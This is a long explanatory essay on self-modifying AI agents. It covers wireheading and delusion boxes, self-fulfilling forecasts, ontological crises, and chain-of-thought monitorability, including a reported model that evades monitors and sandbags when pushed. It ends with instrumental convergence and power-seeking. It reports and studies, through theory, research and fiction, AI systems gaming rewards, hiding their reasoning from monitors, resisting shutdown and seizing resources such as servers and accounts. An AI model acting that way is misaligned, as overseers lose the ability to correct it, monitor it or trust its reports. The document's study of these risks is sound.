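The agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI and its environment as taking turns. AIXI acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and AIXI's next action can depend on everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. No real computer could run AIXI, but the model is useful here because if such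 an agent misbehaves, the cause is its goal and not a lack of skill.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different goals. The reinforcement-learning agent, as mentioned earlier, can use the box to force its reward to 1, but it first has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box by the time

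P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that averages 0.6 needs to be about 71% sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.95 needs to be about 95% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with every step of delay. Suppose the real task takes eight steps, but one observation faked by the box would count as success. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, the box is worth at least P/2 and the real work is worth 1/2⁸, so the agent will use the box once P passes 1/128. Delay reduces the value of a long task so much that the agent would try a box it thought very unlikely to exist.

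The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. Each mistake rules out at least half the weight of the explanations it still considers possible, so it makes roughly −log₂ w mistakes before settling on an explanation with a starting weight of w. If the world takes a million bits to describe, the agent could make a million mistakes before it learns the full description. It makes far fewer before it learns only that there is a box it can program to control what it observes. Once the agent believes this, it programs the box to show something perfectly predictable and stops making mistakes.

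The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many explanations as possible. It can't learn about the outside world from a signal it wrote itself, so it avoids regular use of the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that this might be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. It passes their test, but only because it has no goal besides learning. A knowledge-seeking scheduler might send vans down unfamiliar streets to see what happened, regardless of whether the parcels arrived.

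The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still observe everything else, but the prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau point out that this is dangerous if something in the world could alter the agent's code. To protect itself, the agent has to observe the world, where it will meet surprises that count as prediction mistakes. They thought it would probably find the delusion box "quite appealing" anyway.

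A proof requirement like Schmidhuber's wouldn't prevent this. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could use the box too, since the box does raise the score. Their own results are less formal than proofs and depend on the agent having explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, though a real agent might never find one.

### Hibbard's reply

As described earlier, Hibbard proposed computing utility from a learned model of the world. He explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants the dogs themselves to be happy. A convincing film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

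His agent first spends a training period learning its model. It looks for the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × ρ(q),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the agent's history h, and ρ(q) is a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The agent then matches the description in its goal to something in the model and begins to pursue that goal.

The formula ignores how much utility a model predicts. Otherwise, the scheduler might adopt a forecaster because it predicted high utility. Suppose an optimistic forecaster always gives the bridge a 90% chance of being clear, and a cautious one always gives it 50%. The bridge was clear on two of the last four mornings. The optimistic forecaster gave that record a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081, while the cautious one gave it 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The scheduler should prefer the cautious forecaster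 unless the optimistic one is at least three bits shorter.

But the protection against self-delusion depends on the world remaining partly unpredictable. In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has to track a hidden variable that follows a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. If it stops observing for 69 steps, there is about an even chance that it will miss at least one disturbance, which will make its predictions less accurate. Hibbard notes that if the world were completely predictable, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. Better prediction can therefore weaken the agent's incentive to keep observing. If the scheduler's forecasts become good enough, it might stop checking the live feed and could miss a newly closed road.

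The model also has to be right about the things the goal concerns. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. An agent that makes such mistakes needs better predictions before it needs protection from wireheading. So Hibbard can't make his agent safe by forbidding it to change its model, and he expected real agents to keep learning after training.

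### Forecasts that bring themselves about

An agent can sometimes make its observations more predictable without a delusion box, just by publishing a forecast. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine whose only job is to minimise prediction error. Nobody asks it to influence anything, but people act on its predictions, and some come true because people have read them.

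Suppose the scheduler publishes the chance that tomorrow's delivery slots will sell out. If the forecast is below 50%, customers book as usual and the slots sell out on 20% of days. If it is above 50%, customers rush to book and the slots sell out on 95% of days. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be accurate.

They don't score equally well, though. A common measure of a forecast p's error is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise. For an accurate forecast, this error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 20% and 0.0475 at 95%. A scheduler designed only to minimize this error does better by announcing a shortage every day, because panicking customers are more predictable than calm ones.

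Whether the scheduler would discover this depends on how it learns. If it trains only on records from before the forecasts were public, it will predict 20% and be right. If it keeps adjusting its forecast towards recent results, the outcome depends on where the forecast starts. A forecast that started at 60% would cause a rush, and the scheduler would gradually raise it to 95%, but one that started at 40% would fall to 20%. Either way, the scheduler does not compare the two outcomes and choose the more predictable one.

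A scheduler that tried many forecasting methods and kept the most accurate would tend to choose the shortage. A scheduler that modelled its customers well enough to predict their reaction to each possible forecast might do the same. The old forecaster couldn't have done this deliberately, because its model didn't include anyone reading its forecasts. In this case, a more accurate world model gives the scheduler a new way to influence people without changing its goal.

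The machine may not need a detailed model of itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic that models most of the world roughly and adds detail where it would improve its forecasts. It might have only a rough outside view of itself, which could include a belief in "superpredictors". For example, it might give a merger a 30% chance of happening but believe that events a superpredictor announces happen 90% of the time. If it classifies itself as a superpredictor, announcing the merger looks like a good forecast, and investors who trust it might then make the merger happen. The system in Gwern's story takes on Clippy's role in a similar way, by predicting what a machine like itself would do.

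One possible remedy is to have the scheduler predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. For the delivery slots this gives 20%, which remains accurate after publication. The remedy works less well when people use a forecast to avoid the thing it predicts. If the scheduler correctly predicts that a jam would occur without a warning, and the warning sends drivers another way, the forecast will look wrong because it prevented the jam. Someone who judged the scheduler by its record might then replace it with a less useful one.

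### When the goal refers to something that no longer exists

A new world model can also describe the world in different terms from the old one. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states its model includes, and its goal may refer to some of them. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* considers what happens when the agent replaces its ontology and its old goal is no longer well defined.

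Suppose the scheduler's old model has two states for a parcel, delivered and not delivered, and its utility function gives a point for each delivered parcel. A new model tracks every parcel by camera and predicts lateness, theft and complaints much better. It has states for parcels in a customer's hands, in a locker, on a doorstep or with a neighbour. None of these states is called "delivered", so the utility function cannot score any of them.

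De Blanc's approach was to look for a mapping between the two models that makes corresponding states behave as similarly as possible, and then to carry the goal across. In a simplified version, suppose that 2% of customers complained about parcels the old model called delivered, and 60% about those it called undelivered. Customers complain about 31% of parcels left with a neighbour. To fit that figure, the scheduler treats such a parcel as delivered with weight w, where

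0.02w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.31.

This gives w = 0.5, so a parcel left with a neighbour is worth half a point.

The answer depends on which behaviour the scheduler compares. If it used the chance that the customer eventually receives the parcel, leaving it with a neighbour might score nearly a full point. If it used complaints, a parcel handed to the wrong person could count as perfectly delivered as long as that person kept quiet. The old utility function doesn't specify which comparison to use, because its designers never had to distinguish between these cases. A scheduler trying to preserve its goal could therefore choose a translation that the firm would reject.

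Theorem 16 does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the original utility function can score any outcome. If Hibbard's agent finds no match for its goal, it may fail or keep learning to try to find one. Because the agent continues to learn, a match it has already found may also change, which could make its values drift while the written goal stays the same.

Something similar nearly happens in the hospital in Williams's novel. Prime Intellect has learned to recognise people in its scans by signs such as body temperature and electrical fields. Caroline is so ill that most of these signs are wrong, and Prime Intellect takes several moments to identify the object on the bed as a human being. If it had decided otherwise, it would not have applied the First Law to her. Lawrence has the same difficulty when he adds his rules, because the machine's other associations determine what his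 words mean, which isn't always what he intended.

People often handle changes like this without much trouble. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants a table to eat at, and can use the everyday idea of a table alongside the physics. An agent could likewise keep its old model for scoring plans. But it would still need to translate each of the new model's predictions into the old terms, and it isn't obvious how the scheduler's old terms could describe the neighbour.

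### A machine that retrains itself

The narrator of Richard Ngo's short story *Tinker* (Asimov Press, 2024) is an AI that changes its understanding of physics without any apparent crisis. The company Magma assigns it to chip design, and it decides to build chips from proteins and carbon nanotubes. This requires predicting how molecules behave, so it trains one neural network to simulate the motion of atoms and another to simulate electrons.

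Both simulators pass every test, but the narrator can't follow how they reach their answers. It therefore trains itself to reproduce their outputs from their internal activations, the intermediate numbers each network computes on the way to an answer. At first it does no better than chance. After a few hundred updates it begins to grasp the simulators' rules of thumb, and eventually nanoscale physics feels as predictable to it as pulleys and levers. Its predictions are still less accurate than the simulators', but it now understands them well enough to design with them.

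The story doesn't give a formula for this training. A typical one would minimise

L = the average of (simulator's output − narrator's output)².

L falls as the narrator gets better at predicting molecules. It doesn't measure how the narrator reads instructions or treats its supervisors, but the weights that help it predict molecules may affect those too, just as one weight affected both the bridge and ring road forecasts in the small traffic network. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding a second term to L that penalises changes in the network's answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions.

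The narrator could have kept a copy of itself from before the training and given both versions the same instructions. It tests its other work carefully. It runs each step of its manufacturing process hundreds of times in simulation, and later investigates failures in its chip-building cells one at a time. But no one in the story checks what else the training changed in the narrator.

The story doesn't show that the training did any damage, such as making the narrator more reckless. By the end, the narrator imagines the whole solar system turning into a computer and dismisses the question of whether the humans understand what they have started. But it had shown some of the same confidence before the training, when it stopped listening to its supervisor's instructions because it could predict them, and chose a far more ambitious project than improving the existing chips.

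Magma's staff don't find out either. They take the narrator much more seriously once it produces a working prototype, because a physical chip is harder to lie about than a plan. The chip is good evidence that the narrator can predict molecules, which is what it trained itself to do. The staff then give the narrator whatever resources it asks for, and within months its chips are training its successor.

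## Edits to speed, and what they do to communication

A speed edit only lets an agent work faster with the information it already has, while a more accurate forecaster gives it new information about the world. Although a speed edit is mild, it causes complications because everything around the agent, including people, still runs at the old speed.

### What a thousandfold speed-up changes

Suppose the delivery scheduler makes itself a thousand times as fast, and a driver then takes ten seconds to tell it, "The van with the flat tyre is number twelve." In those ten seconds, the scheduler does as much calculation as it used to do in 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. The narrator of *Tinker*, the Asimov Press story in which an AI retrains itself, finds its supervisor's speech "excruciatingly" slow.

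The scheduler still can't identify the van with the flat tyre until the driver reaches the last word. While it waits, it can prepare a plan for each of the forty vans, then use the right one when the driver says "twelve". Speed can make up for missing information when there are few possibilities. But if each of the forty vans might or might not be running late, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If the scheduler could previously prepare for every combination of twenty vans, a thousandfold speedup lets it do so for about thirty, because ten more vans multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

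Experiments don't get faster either. Suppose that testing a new timetable takes an hour of calculation and nine hours of driving. The speed-up cuts the hour to 3.6 seconds, so the test takes just over nine hours instead of ten. In general, if a fraction p of a job is calculation and the agent does that part s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, making part of a task 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1.11 if that part originally took 10% of the time, and by about 91 if it took 99%. This matters for the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky because a machine that can improve itself by calculation alone could speed up far more than one that has to build chips or run trials.

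Real speed-ups also vary widely from task to task. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, gives two of OpenAI's own examples for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Astra researched cat sitters in 5 minutes 27 seconds, about 5.5 times as fast as a person, who would take 30 minutes. It finished a job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that would otherwise take five hours, which is about 105 times as fast. These times cover a whole search, so they don't measure how fast the model thinks, and the user still has to wait for the cat sitter to reply.

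Running faster is different from running for longer. A program that extends its own time limit, as one experimental research agent did, gets more thinking done but makes everyone else wait longer.

### Bender's extra processors

In "Overclockwise", a 2011 episode of the animated comedy *Futurama*, a speed-up eventually lets a robot called Bender foresee the future. Bender is too slow to play an online war game, so a boy called Cubert overclocks him, running his processor faster than its maker intended. According to The Infosphere's *Overclockwise*, an entry in a fan encyclopaedia, Bender makes the later changes himself. He activates a spare processor he finds in his body, then takes ten more from robots that his manufacturer has sent to capture him. Paste's review, *Futurama* (2011), links his power of prediction to the added processors as well as the faster clock.

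Doubling a chip's clock speed usually produces more heat than adding a second processor. The heat an ordinary chip gives off rises roughly with its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in step with speed, doubling the speed produces about 2³ = 8 times the heat, while a second processor at the original speed only doubles it. But extra processors help only with work that divides into separate parts. If 90% of a job divides, twelve processors finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.9/12) ≈ 5.7 times as fast as one. In the Futurama episode "Overclockwise", Bender first connects himself to a water cooler, then moves into a cave behind Niagara Falls so that the waterfall can cool him.

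Bender's predictions are harder to justify. In one joke, he announces that a jar holds 3,018 jelly beans. After Cubert eats a handful, Bender corrects this to 3,018 rat kidneys. Speed helps Bender get the number right because all the information he needs for counting is in view, but counting faster could not have told him what the objects were.

Bender later tells his colleague Zoidberg to take three steps to the right, and a ceiling fan falls on Zoidberg. To foresee this, Bender would need to know the condition of the fan's fittings, and small errors in such knowledge tend to grow. If a forecast starts with an error of 1 unit that doubles every minute, and becomes useless when the error reaches about 1,000 units, it lasts ten minutes, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Calculating a thousand times as fast would not make the forecast last any longer, but halving the initial error would add one minute.

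Bender's explanation is that the entire universe is now his processor, but a computer made of the whole universe has no part left over to run an exact simulation ahead of events.

The upgrade also makes Bender harder to talk to. When his friend Fry asks what happened to him, Bender promises to use terms Fry can understand, then says that he has "passed the existential singularity". Fry tells him to try harder. Bender also refuses to help Cubert, who is on trial for the overclocking. Gizmodo's *Futurama turns Bender into a god* calls it unclear whether Bender still cares about human concerns. He then changes his mind and gets the case dismissed, so he evidently still has his old attachments. His manufacturer restores his original settings, but Fry and his girlfriend Leela can still read the prediction he wrote for them about their future.

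### Holly's three minutes

In "White Hole", a 1991 episode of the British comedy *Red Dwarf*, the ship's computer, Holly, has become senile. The android Kryten tries to restore her with "intelligence compression", which raises a machine's intelligence but shortens its working life. He first tries it on a talking toaster. Theme Ontology's *White Hole story* gives Holly's new IQ as 12,368, more than double her original score, but she has only about three minutes left to run and promptly switches herself off.

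Kryten knew that the edit would shorten Holly's life but miscalculated by how much. His test on the toaster didn't prevent the mistake, because a toaster is a poor substitute for a ship's computer.

Holly's higher IQ doesn't necessarily mean faster thinking, but a speed edit can involve a similar trade-off, for example if the extra heat wears out the hardware. An agent that thinks s times as fast for a remaining time T does as much thinking as it would have done in time sT at its old speed. To fit a year of thinking at the old speed into three minutes, it would have to think about 175,000 times as fast.

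When the thinking happens matters as well as how much of it there is. Three minutes of very fast thought could be more useful than a slow year if the ship is about to explode, and much less useful if the problem depends on evidence that takes months to arrive. In either case, a ten-second question from the crew uses up more than 5% of Holly's three remaining minutes of life, however quickly she can answer it.

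The crew reactivate her once, after they meet a white hole, an object that spews time into the universe. She proposes setting off a nuclear explosion on a star to knock a planet into the white hole. The crew then vote to let Lister, a crew member, aim the explosion using his experience of playing pool instead of her calculations. Kryten votes that way because of his programming, and another crew member, the Cat, because he dislikes the man who favours Holly's figures. Neither vote depends on whether her figures are right. Lister's shot works, so her calculations are never tested.

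### Three machines that stop talking to people

A machine that thinks much faster than people can still talk to them. Ordinary computers carry out hundreds of millions of operations between keystrokes, and they do other work while they wait. A scheduler running at a thousand times its old speed could hold a thousand conversations at once, each at a normal pace.

In stories where people and the machine can no longer converse, the cause could be speed, compression or the machine's loss of interest. One way to tell these apart is by what would fix the problem. If the machine talks too fast, people could follow a slowed-down recording. If it compresses its messages, they would need a dictionary. Neither a recording nor a dictionary would help if the machine no longer wanted to talk.

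In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer contacts its Soviet counterpart, Guardian. They start with elementary mathematics, soon pass beyond what their makers know, and develop a language their makers can't follow. The main cause is compression, because the messages build on mathematics the scientists have never seen, and even a slow printout would leave them lost. Speed explains why they fall behind so quickly.

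Two delivery schedulers could develop a private code without any advanced mathematics. The report "Van 17 is twenty minutes late because of a jam on the bridge" has 60 characters, or 480 bits at 8 bits each. If both schedulers hold a numbered list of 1,024 common reports, they can send the same message in 10 bits. They could then number the most common sequences of reports, until a single number stood for a whole morning's reports. A depot manager reading the log would see only "613" but could look up its meaning in a copy of the list. The scientists in *Colossus* have no such list, and they also lack the concepts they would need to understand the messages.

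In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man named Theodore falls in love with his operating system, Samantha. When she leaves him, she compares their life together to a book that she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words seem almost endless. Her speed makes Theodore a small part of her life, but she already fills the gaps by talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and she and the other operating systems have begun to communicate without words. Although she says she still loves him, her interest in what she can do elsewhere seems to explain her leaving better than her speed does.

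The computer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) lectures to human audiences and later falls silent. Its lectures show that it could put at least some of its thoughts into human language at a human pace, so neither speed nor compression forced it to stop. Lem doesn't explain the silence, but loss of interest fits best. Golem also talks about higher kinds of mind, separated by gaps that no conversation can cross, so it may have rebuilt itself into something unable to address people. Human observers would find this hard to distinguish from indifference.

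### A reward for short thoughts

Compression can make a machine's reasoning unreadable even if the machine communicates with no one. In *Story Feedback Request*, Towell shared a story written with GPT-4 about SIGMA, a small language model that can write to its own memory. Its makers reward it for short chains of reasoning that it can reuse across many kinds of problem, but they don't directly reward the accuracy of individual steps.

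SIGMA starts saving pieces of reasoning under short labels that it uses in later work. It gives itself a name because this saves 0.043 bits each time it refers to itself. It then merges three of its reasoning modules into one, which makes its reasoning about 6% more compact. This is still self-modification, even though SIGMA doesn't rewrite its source code, because it changes which saved routines SIGMA will use, and these determine its later behaviour.

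The researchers can see which labels SIGMA uses but don't know what the labels mean, although SIGMA hasn't tried to hide anything. SIGMA later gives them a partial dictionary, a program of fewer than 300 lines that runs some of its routines in a form they can read. It warns that the program is only an approximation and might not match its internal reasoning.

SIGMA also gives three researchers different explanations of the same result, each suited to what that researcher finds plausible. All three explanations are correct, but SIGMA chose them because the researchers would accept them, so they are weak evidence of how it reached the result.

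### Why models write down their reasoning

Some real language models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that this method misses some misbehaviour, and warned that it might stop working as developers change how they build models.

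The text a model writes as it works is useful to people partly because the model needs it for long calculations. A standard network passes its internal numbers through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a word. Suppose the stack has 60 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. The network can't finish a 600-step calculation in a single pass if each step depends on the one before. It has to carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes, which a person can read.

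But readable text may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe what led to the answer. If the scheduler writes, "Van 12 should avoid the bridge because of roadworks," anyone can understand the sentence, but it is faithful only if the roadworks affected the choice of route. Korbak and colleagues point out that if someone simply asks an ordinary model to think aloud, the same pressure to look helpful and harmless shapes both its reasoning and its answers. They contrast this with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in the text.

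Researchers call a model monitorable if an observer can identify important things about its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for this than watching only its actions and final answers. OpenAI also reported that people across the industry worry this advantage might be lost as training changes or models grow further.

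### Pressures on the text

A self-editing agent has an incentive to shorten its written reasoning, because writing takes time. Suppose the scheduler writes 300 words of notes for each plan, at 50 words a second, and needs another second to finish. Shortening the notes to 50 words cuts planning time from 7 seconds to 2. If the vans still follow the same routes, this is the kind of speed-up that Everitt and colleagues thought designers might want to permit. But the depot manager used the notes to catch bad plans before they went out. Goal preservation doesn't protect the notes, because the scheduler's utility function counts parcels and kilometres but not explanations.

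Training can have a similar effect. If a correct plan earns a reward of 1 and each word of notes subtracts 0.001, cutting 300 words to 50 raises the reward from 0.70 to 0.95 as long as the plan stays correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the remaining 50 words. Penalising a model for what its notes reveal could be worse, because the model might learn to change the notes and keep the behaviour.

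OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied such pressures using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything down. A model that can do more of its reasoning this way may leave less in the text for a monitor to find. This ability improved with some changes to the network's architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

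The second measure is controllability, or how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can both increase it.

The researchers called both measures imperfect, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model has hidden anything. But they concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as developers make them more capable. The perplexity result is the hardest to avoid, because developers train networks on huge amounts of text to make them better at predicting it. A company could drop a length penalty fairly easily, but giving up better prediction would make the model much less useful.

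### Reasoning in internal numbers

A network can also do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in words, as the later systems in *AI 2027* do. A looped transformer, for example, allows this by passing its numbers through the same layers several times before producing a word. In the earlier example, a network that went through its 60 layers four times could do 240 steps for each word, so a calculation of 600 steps would need three words instead of ten.

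Researchers could still record the intermediate results inside the network and study them as slowly as they liked, but they wouldn't know what the numbers meant without something like the manager's list of codes. Writing that list would pose the same difficulty as reading the network's weights.

Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers and that several AI safety experts were alarmed. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that warned how fragile monitoring a model's reasoning could be.

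### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

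The evidence in OpenAI's overview that Astra can conceal its reasoning comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to evade monitoring. Bensinger's news report describes the model as more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally, which might suggest that it does so on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and took this to mean that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that require little reasoning. That is reassuring only while models still have to write out long calculations, and the amount they can do without writing seems to be increasing.

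OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Fewer flags can mean better behaviour or worse detection. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor flagged 80 of those cases. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times under one that caught only 40% of cases.

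Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes the first explanation more plausible, but the flag count alone can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

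### Training a model to explain itself

Some of the lost readability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought and Y is the output. H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

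Suppose the scheduler sends a van over the bridge half the time and round the ring road the other half, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the notes don't help the reader guess the route, the mutual information is zero. If they let the reader guess correctly 90% of the time for either route, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on invented documents. All three became easier to monitor. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

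Reasoning that predicts the output doesn't necessarily explain it. If the scheduler's notes said only "ring road", the manager could predict every ring road trip without learning why the scheduler chose it. Bakker and Anwar found, however, that their training made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence that the models did more than announce their answers early. But a scheduler with write access could delete its notes to save time, unless its goal gave some weight to the manager being able to read them.

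## From self-editing to seeking power

Stories about self-editing machines often end with the machine holding computers, money or weapons that nobody gave it. Prime Intellect replaces all the world's radioactive material, and HQU, in Gwern's Clippy story, secures its hardware so that its reward stays high. Neither machine had power as its goal. The source of the drive for resources is clearer in two other novels, where a programmer wrote part of it into the machine.

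### P-1 and ELOPe

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) begins with a student, Gregory Burgess, who writes a program to break into computers and hides it in a part of his university's IBM mainframe that he labels P-1. The program follows any link it finds to another machine, tries to get in, and records its failures to adjust the next attempt. When it succeeds, it installs a copy of itself and everything it has learned. According to Kirkus Reviews (1977), it gets into 114 systems on the first day.

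The program's reach comes partly from Burgess and partly from its own adjustments. After the university detects an early version and expels him, he adds code to help the program avoid detection. That code works so well that when he later tries to kill the program, it stops answering and he assumes it is dead. After three years, it controls 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory, and it speaks fluent English.

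Spreading to other computers was P-1's purpose, not a means to some other goal. It tells Burgess that looking for resources and avoiding detection were similar enough to hunger and fear to start a mind growing. In pursuing this purpose, P-1 also pays Burgess to build a 4-gigabyte memory unit, with about 70% as much memory as all its mainframes combined. It wants a secure military computer to live in, and it kills an investigator by altering an air traffic display. SF Encyclopedia's *Ryan, Thomas J* describes it as seeking sapience and power through a network of slaved copies. Moving into a single building is a mistake, because soldiers can attack a building much more easily than 20,000 scattered machines.

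In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an internet company builds ELOPe, which rewords emails to make them more persuasive. It works but uses so much computing power that a manager threatens to remove it from the servers. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), ELOPe's lead developer, David Ryan, then spends a night giving it access to all the company's internal mail, with the goal of defending and advancing the project. Soon 5,000 servers arrive from other divisions.

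David's change is a goal edit, although a person made it rather than the program. It makes ELOPe help itself instead of whoever is writing an email. ELOPe's later actions serve the new goal fairly directly. It gets the servers the project needs to survive, and it locks people out of their accounts when they look closely enough to threaten it. Wayland (2012), a reviewer for a science fiction newsletter, adds that ELOPe arranges for weapons at an offshore data centre, and that David can no longer remove his code when he decides to. The synopsis at Powell's, a bookshop, describes the AI as pursuing "its own agenda", although David wrote that agenda.

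So neither novel does much to show that a delivery scheduler would behave this way. Its makers asked it to get parcels delivered on time and never told it to spread or defend itself. Showing that it would do so anyway requires an argument that applies even to goals that don't mention power.

### Why power helps with most goals

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a terminal goal. The scheduler's terminal goal is to deliver parcels, and keeping its van working is an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will share some instrumental ones, such as more computing power, continued operation and freedom from interference. Omohundro argued for it in his 2008 paper on AI drives, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

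Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, summarise the argument as it applies to shutdown. An agent can't achieve most goals once it is off, so staying on is useful for a wide range of goals. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The scheduler can't deliver the afternoon's parcels if the manager turns it off at noon, and it couldn't cancel them either if that were its job.

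The argument that an AI would seek more computing power is stronger if the AI can edit its own code. An ordinary scheduler that finds the best plan for forty vans in a minute gains almost nothing from another thousand servers, because its code has no use for them. If it could rewrite itself, it could use them to simulate drivers, test new forecasters or search for further edits.

But a resource can be useful without being worth taking. Suppose the scheduler earns 1,000 points a day, and secretly using another department's servers would raise this to 1,010. If the firm catches it, the firm replaces it and it earns nothing. With a chance q of getting caught, the theft pays only if

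(1 − q) × 1,010 > 1,000,

so q has to be below about 1%. If the servers would bring in 10,000 points, the theft would pay at any risk below 90%. A firm with forty vans has only so many parcels to deliver, which keeps the scheduler nearer the first case. An agent whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible has no such ceiling.

### Counting end states

Alex Turner, who doubted that trained systems become reward optimizers, had earlier developed a mathematical version of the argument with colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose the scheduler can either let the manager switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and settle into any of three others: running the vans, the warehouse or the accounts. Give each of the four end states a random reward, drawn independently from the same range. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there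 is a three in four chance that reaching the best one requires staying on. If staying on gives access to n end states, the chance is n/(n + 1).

The rewards don't have to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 possible orders, and in 18 of those the agent has to stay on to reach the best reward. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries, where most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep more options open.

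A trained system's goals are not random, though. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce a scheduler that ranks stopping on request above everything else, and the tenth produces one with random rewards. The chance that staying on is best falls from 75% to 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. Training could also raise that chance, for instance if the firm rewarded the scheduler for every hour without an interruption.

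The count also depends on which outcomes the goal scores differently. If the scheduler's goal gives the vans, the warehouse and the accounts the same score, there are only two outcomes to compare, and the chance drops to one in two. And the case compares staying on with switching off, while taking over a military computer is a much bigger step. The same reasoning would apply there only if seizing the computer opened up more end states than leaving it alone, and if the agent could plan well enough to reach them.

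Philosophers disagree about how much survives these qualifications. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the arguments, concedes that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. It also considers Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI as a collection of separate services, which need not be agents or seek power by default, but notes that there may be pressures away from that arrangement. For example, a courier firm could buy separate routing and forecasting services and have a manager connect them, but a single scheduler that controls everything might well be cheaper.

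"Argument" seems to me too strong a word for the counting argument, which gives only a default expectation, and a weak one once we know anything about how an agent got its goal.

### Power for an unchanged goal

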